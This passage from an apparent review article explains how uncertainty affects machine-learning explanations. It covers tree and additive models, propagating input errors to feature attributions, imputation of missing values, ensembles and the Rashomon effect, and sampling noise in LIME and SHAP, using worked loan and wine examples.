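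A decision tree divides cases into groups called leaves and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each leaf. If the designer prints the counts for each leaf, a reader can see both kinds of uncertainty. A leaf where 100 of 200 borrowers repaid and a leaf where 1 of 2 repaid both predict a 50% repayment rate. If every repayment rate was equally plausible beforehand, the true rate has a 95% probability of being between 43% and 57% in the first leaf, and between 9% and 91% in the second.

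These counts can mislead in two ways. First, the outermost leaves have no outer edge, so a leaf for incomes above £50,000 gives an applicant on £5 million the same prediction and count as one on £55,000. Sokol and colleagues note that bounding the leaves on all sides could drastically change both the predictions and the uncertainty estimates. Second, the counts are biased because the training algorithm chose splits that separate the outcomes well. A leaf where both borrowers repaid may exist only because the algorithm searched until it found one. The designer can reduce this bias by recalculating the averages with data not used to choose the splits.

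An additive model has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the curves' values. A popular version is the explainable boosting machine, which builds each curve from many small trees. The curves are easy to read, but they do not show how much they would change with different training data. To estimate this, the designer usually uses the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the training data, retraining the model on each and plotting a band around the resulting curves.

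Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, tested intervals obtained by retraining the model on simulated data, where they knew the true relationship. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 29% to 51% of the time. Part of the reason may be that retraining cannot reveal an error that all the retrained models share. Their alternative averages the trees instead of adding them up, which makes the model mathematically simple enough to derive intervals from a formula. These intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but they were five to seven times as wide, and the model's predictions were less accurate than those of the standard version.

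The guarantee behind these bands holds only if the outcome is a sum of separate effects and the noise is equally large everywhere. Suppose a 19-year-old with an income of £150,000 applies for a loan. The bank may have many customers aged 19 and many who earn £150,000, so both curves have narrow bands at those points. But it may have no 19-year-old customers who earn £150,000, and the plots would not show this.

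Schleibaum, Teusch and colleagues (2026), in *EviNAM*, built an additive model that estimates both kinds of uncertainty without an ensemble. A small network for each feature contributes to the prediction and to three further numbers, from which the model calculates the uncertainties. In tests on simulated data, epistemic uncertainty rose outside the range of the training data, as it should. On real data, the model predicted quantities about as well as other additive models but did much worse on some classification tasks. It recognised 48% of letters, compared with 88% for an ensemble of additive networks. Schleibaum and colleagues acknowledge criticism that this type of method measures epistemic uncertainty poorly.

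The additive form creates another problem because one familiar feature can limit the total uncertainty. In EviNAM, epistemic uncertainty is 1/√*ν*, where *ν* is a sum of positive contributions from the features. If a familiar income contributes 3, *ν* is at least 3 and the uncertainty cannot exceed 0.58, however unusual the applicant's age is.

### Readable models and uncertainty as one idea

Sokol and colleagues argue that readable models and uncertainty estimates are two views of the same idea. Every uncertainty estimate depends on assumptions, such as whether a decision boundary can curve. A readable model makes its assumptions explicit, so people can judge whether they suit the problem and whether to trust the estimates. The estimates in turn show where the model is weak, which helps people understand it. Sokol and colleagues also call readability necessary for a strong notion of uncertainty.

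Sokol and colleagues also prefer uncertainty estimates that come from the model itself to ones corrected afterwards. A designer can lower a linear classifier's confidence far from the data by adding an extra class for the empty background, but the corrected output no longer follows from the model's own assumptions. They see the need for such a correction as a sign that another type of model would be better.

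The evidence supports only the weaker claim that explicit assumptions make an estimate easier to check, not that they make it right. Anyone can work out that the 99.995% estimate for the applicant on £130,000 comes from extending a line, but that does not make it more reliable. Logistic regression can be overconfident even when its assumptions are true. The Gaussian kernel is still a default, although its smoothness assumption has been explicit from the start.

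Gaussian processes are also a reason to doubt that readability is necessary. Nobody could work through the calculations for one with thousands of training cases, but its assumptions are explicit and its variance follows from them. The argument seems to require transparency in Roscher and colleagues' sense, rather than a model simple enough for a person to follow.

Uncertainty estimates usually come from ensembles, which Sokol and colleagues describe as unintelligible to humans. They concede that readable models lack dedicated methods for estimating the two kinds of uncertainty, and they used ensembles in their experiments for practical reasons. A bank could make its decisions with one small tree and use a hundred others only to estimate uncertainty. An applicant could read the tree that refused her, but it would not show her why the bank was unsure. Post hoc explainers have a similar weakness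 because they are separate from the model that made the decision.

This difficulty is less serious for additive models. Averaging a hundred of them gives another additive model, still with one curve per feature, whereas averaging a hundred small trees does not give a small tree. A band around each curve can show how much the averaged models disagree. The bootstrap bands for explainable boosting machines work this way, so an ensemble can be readable. In Fang and colleagues' simulations, however, the bootstrap intervals were much too narrow.

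### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

Bhatt and colleagues claim that reporting uncertainty is a form of transparency. They use "transparency" more broadly than Roscher and colleagues do, to include information about how a model behaves in individual cases. Most researchers have tried to provide this information through explanations, but the reasons for a prediction do not show whether the model had learned enough to make it.

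A model's uncertainty estimates need to be calibrated, because a wrong estimate misinforms the user. Suppose a doctor reviews every case in which a model estimates more than a 5% chance of error. If the estimates are too high, the doctor will spend time on cases that the model got right. If they are too low, errors will go unreviewed, and some patients will get unnecessary treatment while others miss treatment they need. Even a well-calibrated estimate may not be useful. If 90% of all borrowers repay, a model that gives every applicant a 90% chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated, but the figure does not distinguish one applicant from another.

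Uncertainty estimates show how sure a model is, but not why. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) points out that a single confidence figure does not distinguish a difficult case from a poorly trained model. Seuss (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability*, calls explanation and uncertainty two sides of the same coin, and wants systems to also report where their uncertainty comes from. For example, a program that recognises emotions might report that something covering a person's mouth makes it only 30% sure that the person is sad. Bhatt and colleagues themselves use a separate method, CLUE, to find the features responsible for a model's uncertainty.

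Dividing the uncertainty into its two kinds partly answers this objection. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats high epistemic uncertainty as a new form of explanation, because it indicates that the model had insufficient training. Separate figures are more informative than a single one, but they are only as reliable as the division itself, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. High epistemic uncertainty also does not identify what was missing from the training. For example, if it is high for a 95-year-old patient, the hospital still needs someone who knows that the training data stop at age 80.

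## How uncertainty in the inputs reaches an explanation

An explainer, like the model, treats an applicant's recorded income as exact, even if it was mistyped. If her true income is a little higher or lower, the correct figure might have led to a different explanation. How different depends on both the explainer and the model.

### Propagating an error to the explanation

*Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) treats an explanation as a function *e*(*x*, *f*) of the input *x* and the model *f*. For a feature attribution, this function returns one number for each feature. The methods engineers use to carry input uncertainty through to a prediction therefore also work for an explanation.

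Suppose the recorded input is *x* and the true one is *x* + Δ*x*, where the error Δ*x* is zero on average and has the covariance matrix **Σ**. If the error is small, the explanation changes almost in proportion to it:

*e*(*x* + Δ*x*, *f*) ≈ *e*(*x*, *f*) + **J**Δ*x*

**J** is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which attribution *i* changes as feature *j* changes. Since *e*(*x*, *f*) is fixed, all the variation comes from **J**Δ*x*. Its covariance is the average of **J**Δ*x*Δ*x*ᵀ**J**ᵀ, and the average of Δ*x*Δ*x*ᵀ is **Σ**, so

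Cov(*e*) ≈ **JΣJ**ᵀ

A chart with a separate error bar for each feature shows only the diagonal of this matrix, so it does not show which attributions rise and fall together.

The alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Draw a possible error from the distribution of input errors and add it to the recorded input.
2. Run the explainer on the result, without changing the model.
3. Repeat the first two steps, for example 1,000 times.
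4. Calculate the mean and covariance of the explanations, or plot them all.

The simulation works for errors of any size and distribution. The formula is only an approximation, but it can take less computation. A program can estimate **J** by changing one feature at a time by a tiny amount and rerunning the explainer, which takes one extra run per feature. It can then apply the formula to any amount of noise without rerunning the explainer, whereas the simulation must be repeated for each amount.

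The model *f* = *x*₁² + 2*x*₂ predicts 11 at the point (3, 1). The errors in the two inputs are independent, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, so **Σ** has 0.25 and 1 on its diagonal. The gradient is (2*x*₁, 2), which is (6, 2) at this point. The first attribution, 2*x*₁, changes by 2 for every unit of *x*₁, so its variance is 2² × 0.25 = 1. The second is always 2, so its variance is 0.

Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives a different explanation, (2*x*₁², 2*x*₂), which is (18, 2) at this point. The derivatives of its two entries are 4*x*₁ = 12 and 2, so the variances are 12² × 0.25 = 36 and 2² × 1 = 4. A third method, Integrated Gradients, averages each feature's gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the real one and multiplies the average by that feature's change from the reference. With (0, 0) as the reference, it gives (*x*₁², 2*x*₂).

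| Explanation | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 ± 1 | 2 ± 0 |
| Gradient times input | 18 ± 6 | 2 ± 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 ± 3 | 2 ± 2 |

The variance of the prediction is 6² × 0.25 + 2² × 1 = 13, and the second feature contributes 4 of those 13 units. Its gradient, however, would be reported as "2 ± 0", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that nothing about the feature is uncertain, even though its value is. The gradients of a linear model are constant however noisy the inputs are, so a stable explanation does not mean that the prediction is certain.

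*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which input changes too small to see drastically altered gradient explanations without changing the predictions. Neural network gradients are irregular, and Integrated Gradients averages out only part of this irregularity.

In this example, Integrated Gradients comes closest to describing the uncertainty of the prediction. Its variances of 9 and 4 add up to the prediction's variance of 13, because its attributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the prediction for the reference input. If the errors were correlated, or the model combined the two features, the sum would also have to include the off-diagonal entries.

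The formula is accurate at (3, 1), where it gives the first gradient-times-input attribution a standard deviation of 6 and an exact calculation for normally distributed errors gives 6.04. At *x*₁ = 0, the derivative 4*x*₁ is zero, so the formula predicts no variation, but the true standard deviation is about 0.7.

### Tests on digits and cars

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the formula with simulations for two small neural networks. One recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and the other predicted the fuel consumption of cars from nine features in the Auto MPG data. They explained ten randomly chosen cases from each dataset with five attribution methods:

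- *Saliency* uses the gradient.
- *Gradient times input* and *Integrated Gradients* work as described above.
- *Guided backpropagation* is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.
- *Occlusion* hides part of the input and records how much the output changes.

They added bell-shaped noise to every feature, using the same standard deviation for each and varying it in steps from 0.000001 to 0.5. In separate runs, they left the input unchanged and added noise to the weights of the network's last layer (64 weights in the car model and 640 in the digit model). To compare methods whose attributions differ in scale, they divided the total variance of the attributions by the number of attributions and by the squared length of the original explanation. In the worked example, this measure is 0.0125 for the gradient and 0.061 for gradient times input.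 It does not show which feature's attribution is uncertain.

Chiaburu and colleagues found three patterns. In the first, the formula and the simulation agreed, and the variance of the explanation grew in proportion to the variance of the noise. In the second, both gave a variance of zero for small amounts of noise. In the third, once the noise fell below a certain amount, the simulated variance stayed on a plateau, however small the noise became.

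| Source of noise | Saliency and guided backpropagation | Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, cars | Zero | Agreement | Agreement |
| Inputs, digits | Plateau | Plateau | Agreement |
| Last-layer weights, both | Agreement | Agreement | Agreement |

Both unusual patterns involve ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These units make the network a set of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. As long as noise does not push a car across an edge, the gradient stays the same, which accounts for the zeros. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that explanation methods often fail to propagate uncertainty reliably, but that seems too harsh for this pattern. The slope does not change, as with the "2 ± 0" in the worked example, though it would be a mistake to read the zero as describing the prediction.

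The plateau is more troubling, because the explanation varies a lot even when the input is almost exact. When Chiaburu and colleagues removed the ReLU units from the digit network, the plateaus disappeared. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients then agreed with the formula, and the variation in the other two gradient methods' explanations dropped to zero. Chiaburu and colleagues tentatively suggest that ReLU limits how sensitive explanations are to noise.

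A single ReLU unit shows how a plateau can arise. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If the recorded input is exactly 0, half of all errors give a slope of 0 and half a slope of 1, so the standard deviation of the slope is 0.5 whether a typical error is 0.1 or 0.000001. Software usually sets the slope at 0 to be 0, so a test step of 0.001 gives a derivative of 1/0.001 = 1,000, and the formula wrongly predicts a standard deviation of 100 for the larger error and 0.001 for the smaller one. Images of digits may put the inputs of many units at or near 0, because most of their pixels have the same background value, but the experiments did not test this.

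The formula's perfect record for noise in the weights comes from an easy test. The last layer of such a network calculates a weighted sum, so its output and most of the explanations change in exact proportion to that layer's weights. A formula that assumes proportional change can hardly fail here. Noise in earlier layers would be a harder test. The paper uses noise in the weights to represent epistemic uncertainty, but the networks that a designer could get by retraining differ in every layer.

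Chiaburu and colleagues recommend comparing the two estimates before reporting either. If the estimates diverge, the explanation may be unreliable for that amount of noise. They also acknowledge that real errors can be skewed, or larger for some cases than for others, unlike the noise they used. The computation needed to estimate **J** depends on the data. It takes nine extra runs for a car but 2,352 for an image of a digit, because they stored each image as 28 by 28 pixels in three colour channels.

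### Showing the uncertainty or suppressing it

Someone who knows that a reading is uncertain can add error bars to its attribution, or can change the explanation so that it relies less on that reading. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, tested both options. To show the uncertainty, they used the Monte Carlo method. To suppress it, they changed the way LIME fits its linear model. In addition to the usual penalty for differing from the original model's predictions, they added

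λ × Σ (σ × *w*)²

where *w* is a feature's weight in the linear model, σ is the standard deviation of its error, and Σ here means the sum over all features. A larger λ makes it more expensive to put weight on an uncertain feature.

In the worked example, suppose that LIME's altered copies vary independently with a variance of 1 and that λ is 1. Without the penalty, LIME finds slopes of 6 and 2. The penalty divides each slope by 1 + σ², which gives 4.8 and 1. The second slope is then half its true size, although it was the only number in the explanation that was completely certain. Suppression therefore produces an explanation that describes a more cautious model than the one that made the prediction.

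When features are related, LIME can also shift weight from uncertain features to others. For one wine in the study, suppression shrank alcohol's contribution to the quality score from +2.5 to +1.3 and vinegar taint's from −1.2 to −0.5, while sulphur dioxide's rose from 0.9 to 1.4. The total of the contributions rose slightly, from 2.3 to 2.6.

In a more thorough approach, Wang and colleagues also applied a similar penalty while training the model. The model itself then relies less on uncertain features, and the explanation matches it better. But this requires access to the training process, and too large a penalty makes the predictions worse.

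Wang and colleagues ran simulations with data on 1,599 Portuguese red wines. A small neural network predicted quality from five chemical properties, and they added noise to two of them, alcohol and volatile acidity. They measured the gap between the explainer's prediction for a noisy reading and the network's prediction for the original reading. Suppression usually helped most where ordinary LIME had imitated the network poorly. The two ways of suppressing also produced similar explanations, and the typical distance between them was less than a fifth of the distance between suppressed and ordinary explanations.

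However, this measure favours suppression, because an explainer scores better by ignoring the noise, even if the network's prediction changes with it. Wang and colleagues accept that ordinary and suppressed explanations have different purposes, and recommend showing them together, with the ordinary one as the main explanation.

They then asked people to act as quality inspectors who accept a wine if it deserves more than 50 points out of 100. After interviewing 12 people, they ran an online experiment and analysed the answers of 131 participants. Each participant used two of five versions of the system and judged 15 wines with each, all with predicted scores close to 50. One version gave only the predicted score with its uncertainty. Each of the others added an ordinary attribution, an attribution with its uncertainty, a suppressed attribution, or a suppressed attribution with its remaining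 uncertainty.

| Result | Ordinary | Uncertainty shown | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | No significant difference from ordinary |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Trust, from −3 to 3 | 1.35 | No significant difference from ordinary | 1.92 |

Showing the uncertainty slowed people down without improving their decisions. With suppression, they made more correct decisions and reported more trust and confidence. The combined version had similar effects on trust, but correct decisions and confidence were not significantly higher than with the ordinary explanation. None of these versions brought participants' own estimates of each wine's score significantly closer to the true score than the ordinary explanation did, although the paper's summary reports better "decision quality" with suppression.

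Wang and colleagues chose only wines for which the system's prediction was on the correct side of 50, so a participant who copied the system every time would have scored 15 out of 15. This limits what the results can support, because anything that made people trust the system more was likely to improve their decisions. A bank could not count on the same effect, because its model makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues expect suppression to encourage misplaced trust when predictions are wrong.

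The interviews also show how people can misread both displays. One participant became less certain of the score after seeing error bars on the individual contributions, although those bars only broke down an uncertainty the system had already shown. Another thought vinegar taint should have raised a wine's score instead of lowering it by 0.1, and because the uncertainty was 1.0, she added a full point to her estimate. She also believed that suppression would eliminate the uncertainty in the measurements and make the score more accurate, although the measurements remained just as uncertain.

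The results also varied with participants' tolerance for uncertainty. When the system showed the uncertainty of its attributions, the more tolerant participants' estimates differed from the system's score by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the less tolerant. With ordinary explanations, the less tolerant group was also much less confident (0.64 against 1.81), but suppression raised its confidence to 1.86. The analysis was exploratory and based on three survey questions.

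### Missing and imputed values

The applicant who left out her debts is a harder case than a noisy wine reading, because the prediction depends heavily on the missing value. She is equally likely to owe nothing or £20,000, and the model gives her a 95% chance of repaying if she owes nothing and a 5% chance if she owes £20,000. Suppose the model is a logistic regression and its average prediction for all applicants is 50%. If a program fills in £10,000, the prediction is 50% and SHAP gives the debts an attribution of zero. Her debts then appear to have made no difference, when their true attribution is either +45 or −45 percentage points.

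The propagation formula does not help much here, because it extends the slope at £10,000 in a straight line. It gives a standard deviation of 74 percentage points, which would take the prediction below 0% and above 100%. A simulation that draws from the two candidate values gives a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, and a plot of its results shows that no prediction between the two resulting values is possible.

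In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) prove that in a linear model with one feature, any missing value replaced with the feature's average gets a Shapley value, the quantity SHAP estimates, of zero. A feature can therefore seem unimportant merely because many of its values are missing from the test data. Missing values in the training data can instead make a feature seem more important, because they may make the fitted slope steeper.

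Vo and colleagues also deleted between 20% and 80% of the values in four datasets and compared ways of filling them in, which statisticians call imputation. In data on Californian house prices, latitude was the most important feature when nothing was missing. With 20% of the values missing, every method they tried put median income first. The method with the most accurate predictions was not the one that best preserved the explanations:

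| Method, with 20% missing | Error in predictions | Error in Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| missForest (predicts missing values with decision trees) | 0.174 | 0.061 |
| DIMV (predicts them from correlations between features) | 0.239 | 0.054 |
| XGBoost (a tree model that accepts missing values) | 0.223 | 0.354 |

Vo and colleagues conclude that training XGBoost directly on incomplete data can seriously damage explanations. Their house-price results are weak evidence for this, because the reference was a linear regression on complete data, and a tree model's Shapley values would probably have differed from that reference even with no data missing.

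A single imputed value can also make an explanation seem more certain than it is, because it looks like a measured value. Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values, repeats the whole analysis for each completed dataset, and adds the variation between the results to the variation within them. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) tested both approaches on simulated data with up to 40% of the values missing, calculating 95% confidence intervals for SHAP importance and two other measures of what a feature does. The intervals contained the true value too rarely with single imputation, but mostly close to 95% of the time with multiple imputation.

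Golchian and Wright then deleted 40% of the values in the same wine data that Wang and colleagues had used. Filling the gaps with averages raised the prediction error only from 0.41 to 0.48, but the importance of alcohol, the most important feature, fell drastically. The confidence intervals also became narrower than with complete data, making the explanation seem more precise despite the missing values. This happens because the average replaces unusually high and low values, which reduces the variation in the data. Multiple imputation kept the prediction error at 0.42 and widened the intervals, as it should. It did well in the simulations partly because it overestimated the variance while the bootstrap underestimated it, and these errors may not cancel elsewhere.

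Imputing missing features can make Shapley values less variable but also less accurate. In *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which whole institutions don't record certain features, such as hospitals that never perform a particular test. They simulated 300 complete records and 6,000 records from three sites that each lacked two of the ten features. In a linear model, using only the complete records, reweighted to match the target population, gave Shapley values with a variance of 0.074 and a squared bias of 0.019. Imputing the missing features and using all the records reduced the variance to 0.008 but increased the squared bias to 0.111, so the total error was larger.

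Li and colleagues got almost the same result from filling in missing values with averages as from MICE, the method behind Golchian and Wright's multiple imputation. One likely reason is that the features in Li and colleagues' simulation were independent, so the recorded ones contained no information about the missing ones. Neighbouring features were correlated in Golchian and Wright's simulations. Li and colleagues propose a method that avoids imputation. It calculates a result from the complete records, then corrects it using the measurements from the incomplete sites, which reduced the total error to 0.052. The method needs enough complete records to learn the correction, and it did poorly with only 100.

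A simpler precaution is to handle the missing values in two ways and compare the explanations. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a model of dementia risk, did this with 38 features. The same six ranked highest whether the gaps were filled with random draws or the model handled them directly, but length of mobile phone use fell from 25th to 34th. The paper bases its interpretation mainly on the features that ranked high both times. *AICO* (2025), a method for testing whether a feature matters, instead leaves out the cases in which that feature is missing. The result applies only to people with a recorded value, who may differ from the rest.

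Counterfactual explanations are especially vulnerable to uncertain inputs because people act on them. Suppose a bank requires an applicant's savings to exceed her debts by £10,000. She has £4,000 in savings and leaves the debts question blank, so the program fills in £5,000 and the bank advises her to save another £11,000. If she actually owes £8,000, she can follow the advice exactly and still be £3,000 short. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) therefore separates two requirements. The model must accept the changed input in the explanation, as it does here, and it must also accept the person's true record after she makes the recommended change, which it would not do if she owed £8,000.

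*Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2023) shows that advice based on a single imputed value may fail, require more effort than necessary or tell people to change the wrong features. Its method uses several imputed versions of the record to look for a low-effort change that is still valid. For this applicant, a version with debts of £8,000 would raise the recommended savings from £11,000 to £14,000. If she owes only £5,000, she will have saved £3,000 more than she needed, which she could have avoided by answering the question about her debts.

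## How uncertainty about the model and noise in the explainer reach an explanation

A bank's explanation for refusing a loan can be unreliable even if the applicant answered every question on the form correctly. The bank could have trained a different model on the same records, and that model might have refused her for other reasons. Many explainers also use random sampling, so running one twice on the same model and application may produce two different lists of reasons. The bank can reduce the uncertainty about the model by collecting data on more borrowers, and it can reduce the sampling noise by giving the explainer more computing time.

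### The explanation distribution

In Bayesian methods, a posterior is the probability distribution over models that remains after training, and an ensemble is a rough substitute for it. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define the explanation distribution as the result of applying an explainer to every model in such a distribution while the input stays the same. If *q* is the distribution over models and *e*(*x*, *f*) is the explanation of model *f* for input *x*, the probability that the explanation belongs to some set *A* is

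*Q*(*A*) = *q*({*f* : *e*(*x*, *f*) ∈ *A*})

For example, *A* could be the set of explanations that rank income first. If 70% of the models have such an explanation, *Q*(*A*) is 0.7. If the explainer uses random numbers, each draw consists of a model and an independent set of random numbers.

The definition requires the explainer to be measurable, which means that the models whose explanations belong to *A* must form a set that has a probability. Common explainers meet this condition for ordinary networks, although Chen and colleagues have to assume it for LIME. The definition does not depend on how the bank obtained its distribution over models, so it covers ensembles of separately trained networks as well as noise in one layer's weights, as in the experiments on digits and cars.

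A distribution over explanations is too much to show an applicant, so Chen and colleagues propose several ways to summarise it. Suppose five models give income attributions of 8, 7, 6, 1 and −2 percentage points.

| Summary | What it measures | Value for income |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average attribution | 4 |
| Variance | The spread between models | 18.5 (a standard deviation of 4.3) |
| Coefficient of variation | The standard deviation relative to the size of the mean | 1.1 |
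| Quantiles | The values that a given share of models do not exceed | −2 (5%), 6 (50%), 8 (95%) |
| Agreement set | The features whose attribution exceeds a threshold in enough of the models | Income exceeds 5 in only 60% of models, so it is left out if the rule requires 80% |

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of some of these summaries. It requires explanations to stay within a bounded range, as they do when an attribution is a difference between two probabilities. Let *P* be the explanation distribution under the exact posterior, which is usually impossible to compute, and *Q* the one under the approximation that the bank actually uses. With *S* sampled models and a range of width *D*, the error of the mean attribution is, with probability 1 − *δ*, at most

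*W*₁(*P*, *Q*) + *D*√(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*S*))

The second term comes from using a limited number of models. For an attribution between 0 and 1 and a probability of 95%, it is 0.61 with 5 models, 0.30 with 20 and 0.04 with 1,000. The first term, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn *Q* into *P*. It does not shrink as the bank samples more models, and nobody can calculate it without knowing *P*. It includes the error from any mistake that all the ensemble members share. The limit does not apply to the variance, the coefficient of variation or the quantiles, the summaries that show disagreement.

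Chen and colleagues tested the framework on simulated electrical power faults, where they knew which part of each voltage signal was abnormal. They trained five networks to recognise 15 kinds of fault and explained the predictions with occlusion. For the seven kinds that were hard to locate, they measured the overlap between the positions with the highest attributions and the true fault, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the five networks' explanations raised the overlap from 0.26 for a single network to 0.30, but lowered it for two kinds of fault, including interruptions. For interruptions, the networks disagreed most around the point where the signal changed, so a map of their disagreement (the coefficient of variation) located the fault much better than the average explanation did, with an overlap of 0.33 against 0.11.

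In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues divided people in US census data into those for whom an ensemble's predictions varied unusually widely and everyone else. The variance of the exact Shapley values was more than five times as high for the first group. This is partly because Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so when models disagree about the prediction, they will usually disagree about some of the attributions too. Their attributions can also differ even when they agree on the prediction.

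### Equally accurate models with different reasons

The statistician Leo Breiman called this kind of multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), he meant that a class of models often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. Researchers now use the term Rashomon set for all the models in a class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that Breiman illustrated the effect with feature attributions that varied from model to model. Unlike a posterior, a Rashomon set assigns no weights to its models, so it shows which explanations are compatible with good performance but not how probable each one is.

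Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separate three questions about such a set: how many good models it contains, how often they make different predictions, and how often they make the same prediction from different features. They trained groups of 100 neural networks. Some groups varied only in their starting weights, others only in the order of the training examples or in which units were randomly switched off during training. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-best models, but their predictions for individual cases differed more. On tabular data, these models also tended to differ most in which features mattered most. The number of good models therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much they differ in the features they use.

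The differences can be larger between models of different types. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models that predicted the same labels, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' SHAP rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5. Agreement was much lower between a tree-based model and a linear one than between two models of the same type. In one example, both types rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions in the tree-based model and age in the linear one.

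Thackshanaramana also argues that more data will not close this gap if the true relationship contains an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Trees can represent interactions, but a linear model has to spread their effect over separate features. The gap is therefore a case of uncertainty about the model class.

In this study, however, "the same prediction" means only the same label. Two models can give the same label with very different scores, and SHAP usually explains the score. If two models gave the same score for every input, their SHAP values would also be the same, provided the program calculated them in the same way. The comparisons show that a bank could make the same decisions with either of two models but have to give its customers different reasons.

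Data scientists can also go wrong when they choose between equally accurate models by how sensible the explanations look. Shaikhina and colleagues describe a data scientist at an insurance company who had several models that predicted claims about equally well. In some of them, a few past accidents lowered the predicted risk for certain drivers. She and a colleague found this implausible, discarded every model that used driving history, and deployed another. It classified more new customers as low-risk than they had expected, and she withdrew it early because she would have had to wait months to check those predictions. The strange attributions may have reflected uncertainty about drivers with no known history, but nobody investigated this.

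### Sets of explanations for the best model

The other models are irrelevant if the applicant wants to know why the bank's model refused her, because they did not make the decision. They matter if she is asking what makes borrowers like her default, since the bank's model is only one attempt at an answer. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, call these purposes model auditing and scientific inquiry. For scientific inquiry, they propose reporting a set of explanations that has a high probability, such as 95%, of containing the explanation of the best possible model in the class, even though nobody knows which model that is.

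Marx and colleagues show that the obvious approach, retraining the model on many samples of the data and reporting the range of explanations, can fail. They simulated data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99, and made the outcome depend on only one of those two. Models trained on 100 different samples consistently underestimated that feature's importance.

A likely reason is that the training method, ridge regression, penalises the sum of the squared weights. Putting a weight of 1 on the real cause gives a sum of 1² = 1, while splitting it evenly between two nearly identical features gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and predicts almost as well. The same penalty applies each time the model is retrained, so the range of explanations can be narrow and miss the right answer.

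Marx and colleagues offer three alternatives. The frequentist method considers every model whose error on the training data is close enough to the lowest, where learning theory determines how close. A program then searches this group for the models with the lowest and highest attribution for a feature. The Bayesian method draws models from the exact posterior and reports the central 95% of their explanations. Exact draws are rarely possible for neural networks, so the conformal method needs only a prior:

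1. Draw a model from the prior and pretend that it is the truth.
2. Use it to generate new outcomes for the real inputs.
3. Train a model on these outcomes, and measure how far its explanation is from that of the model drawn in step 1.
4. Repeat this 100 times. The 96th smallest distance becomes the margin around the explanation of the model trained on the real data.

This procedure measures how wrong explanations tend to be after training, including any error that recurs in every training run. In simulations, the intervals from simple retraining had an average width of 0.25 but contained the true importance only about half the time. The three alternatives reached their 95% target with average widths of 0.97 (Bayesian), 1.05 (conformal) and 3.93 (frequentist). The frequentist intervals are so wide because they have to meet that target whichever model in the class is the true one.

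On real data, some of the sets were narrow enough to support a conclusion. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight were clearly important for predicting cars' fuel consumption, but data on proteins supported no ranking. For images of digits, the uncertainty fell quickly as the number of training examples rose from 10 to 1,000 and was negligible at 10,000, as epistemic uncertainty should be with enough data. But all three methods assume that the true relationship belongs to the chosen class of models. A bank could calculate one set for linear models and another for trees, and the two might not overlap.

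### Sampling noise in LIME and SHAP

Explanations can also vary even when the model stays the same. LIME fits its linear model to randomly altered copies of the case, and each run uses new copies. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) used LIME to explain why an image recognition network had labelled a photograph "Bernese mountain dog". The network has to process every copy, so LIME's running time grows in proportion to the number of copies, and a limit of 20 seconds allowed only about 100. Three runs with 100 copies highlighted noticeably different parts of the photograph.

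SHAP has a similar problem. Programs that compute it often sample the orders in which features become known, and they usually fill in the features that are still unknown with values from a sample of other people's records, called the background. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the same explainer twice on the same model for a loan applicant whom the model refused with high confidence. In one run, the top three reasons were the size of the loan, her existing credit and the length of the loan. In the other, they were her savings, her current account and her credit history.

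If, for example, predictions vary between background records with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 100 records has a standard deviation of 0.3/√100 = 0.03. Two features with attributions of 0.10 and 0.09 could then easily change places. If they swapped values, the usual measure of distance between the two explanations would be only 0.014, but the applicant would get a different main reason. Hwang and colleagues also found in their experiments that distances could be small while the top-ranked features changed substantially.

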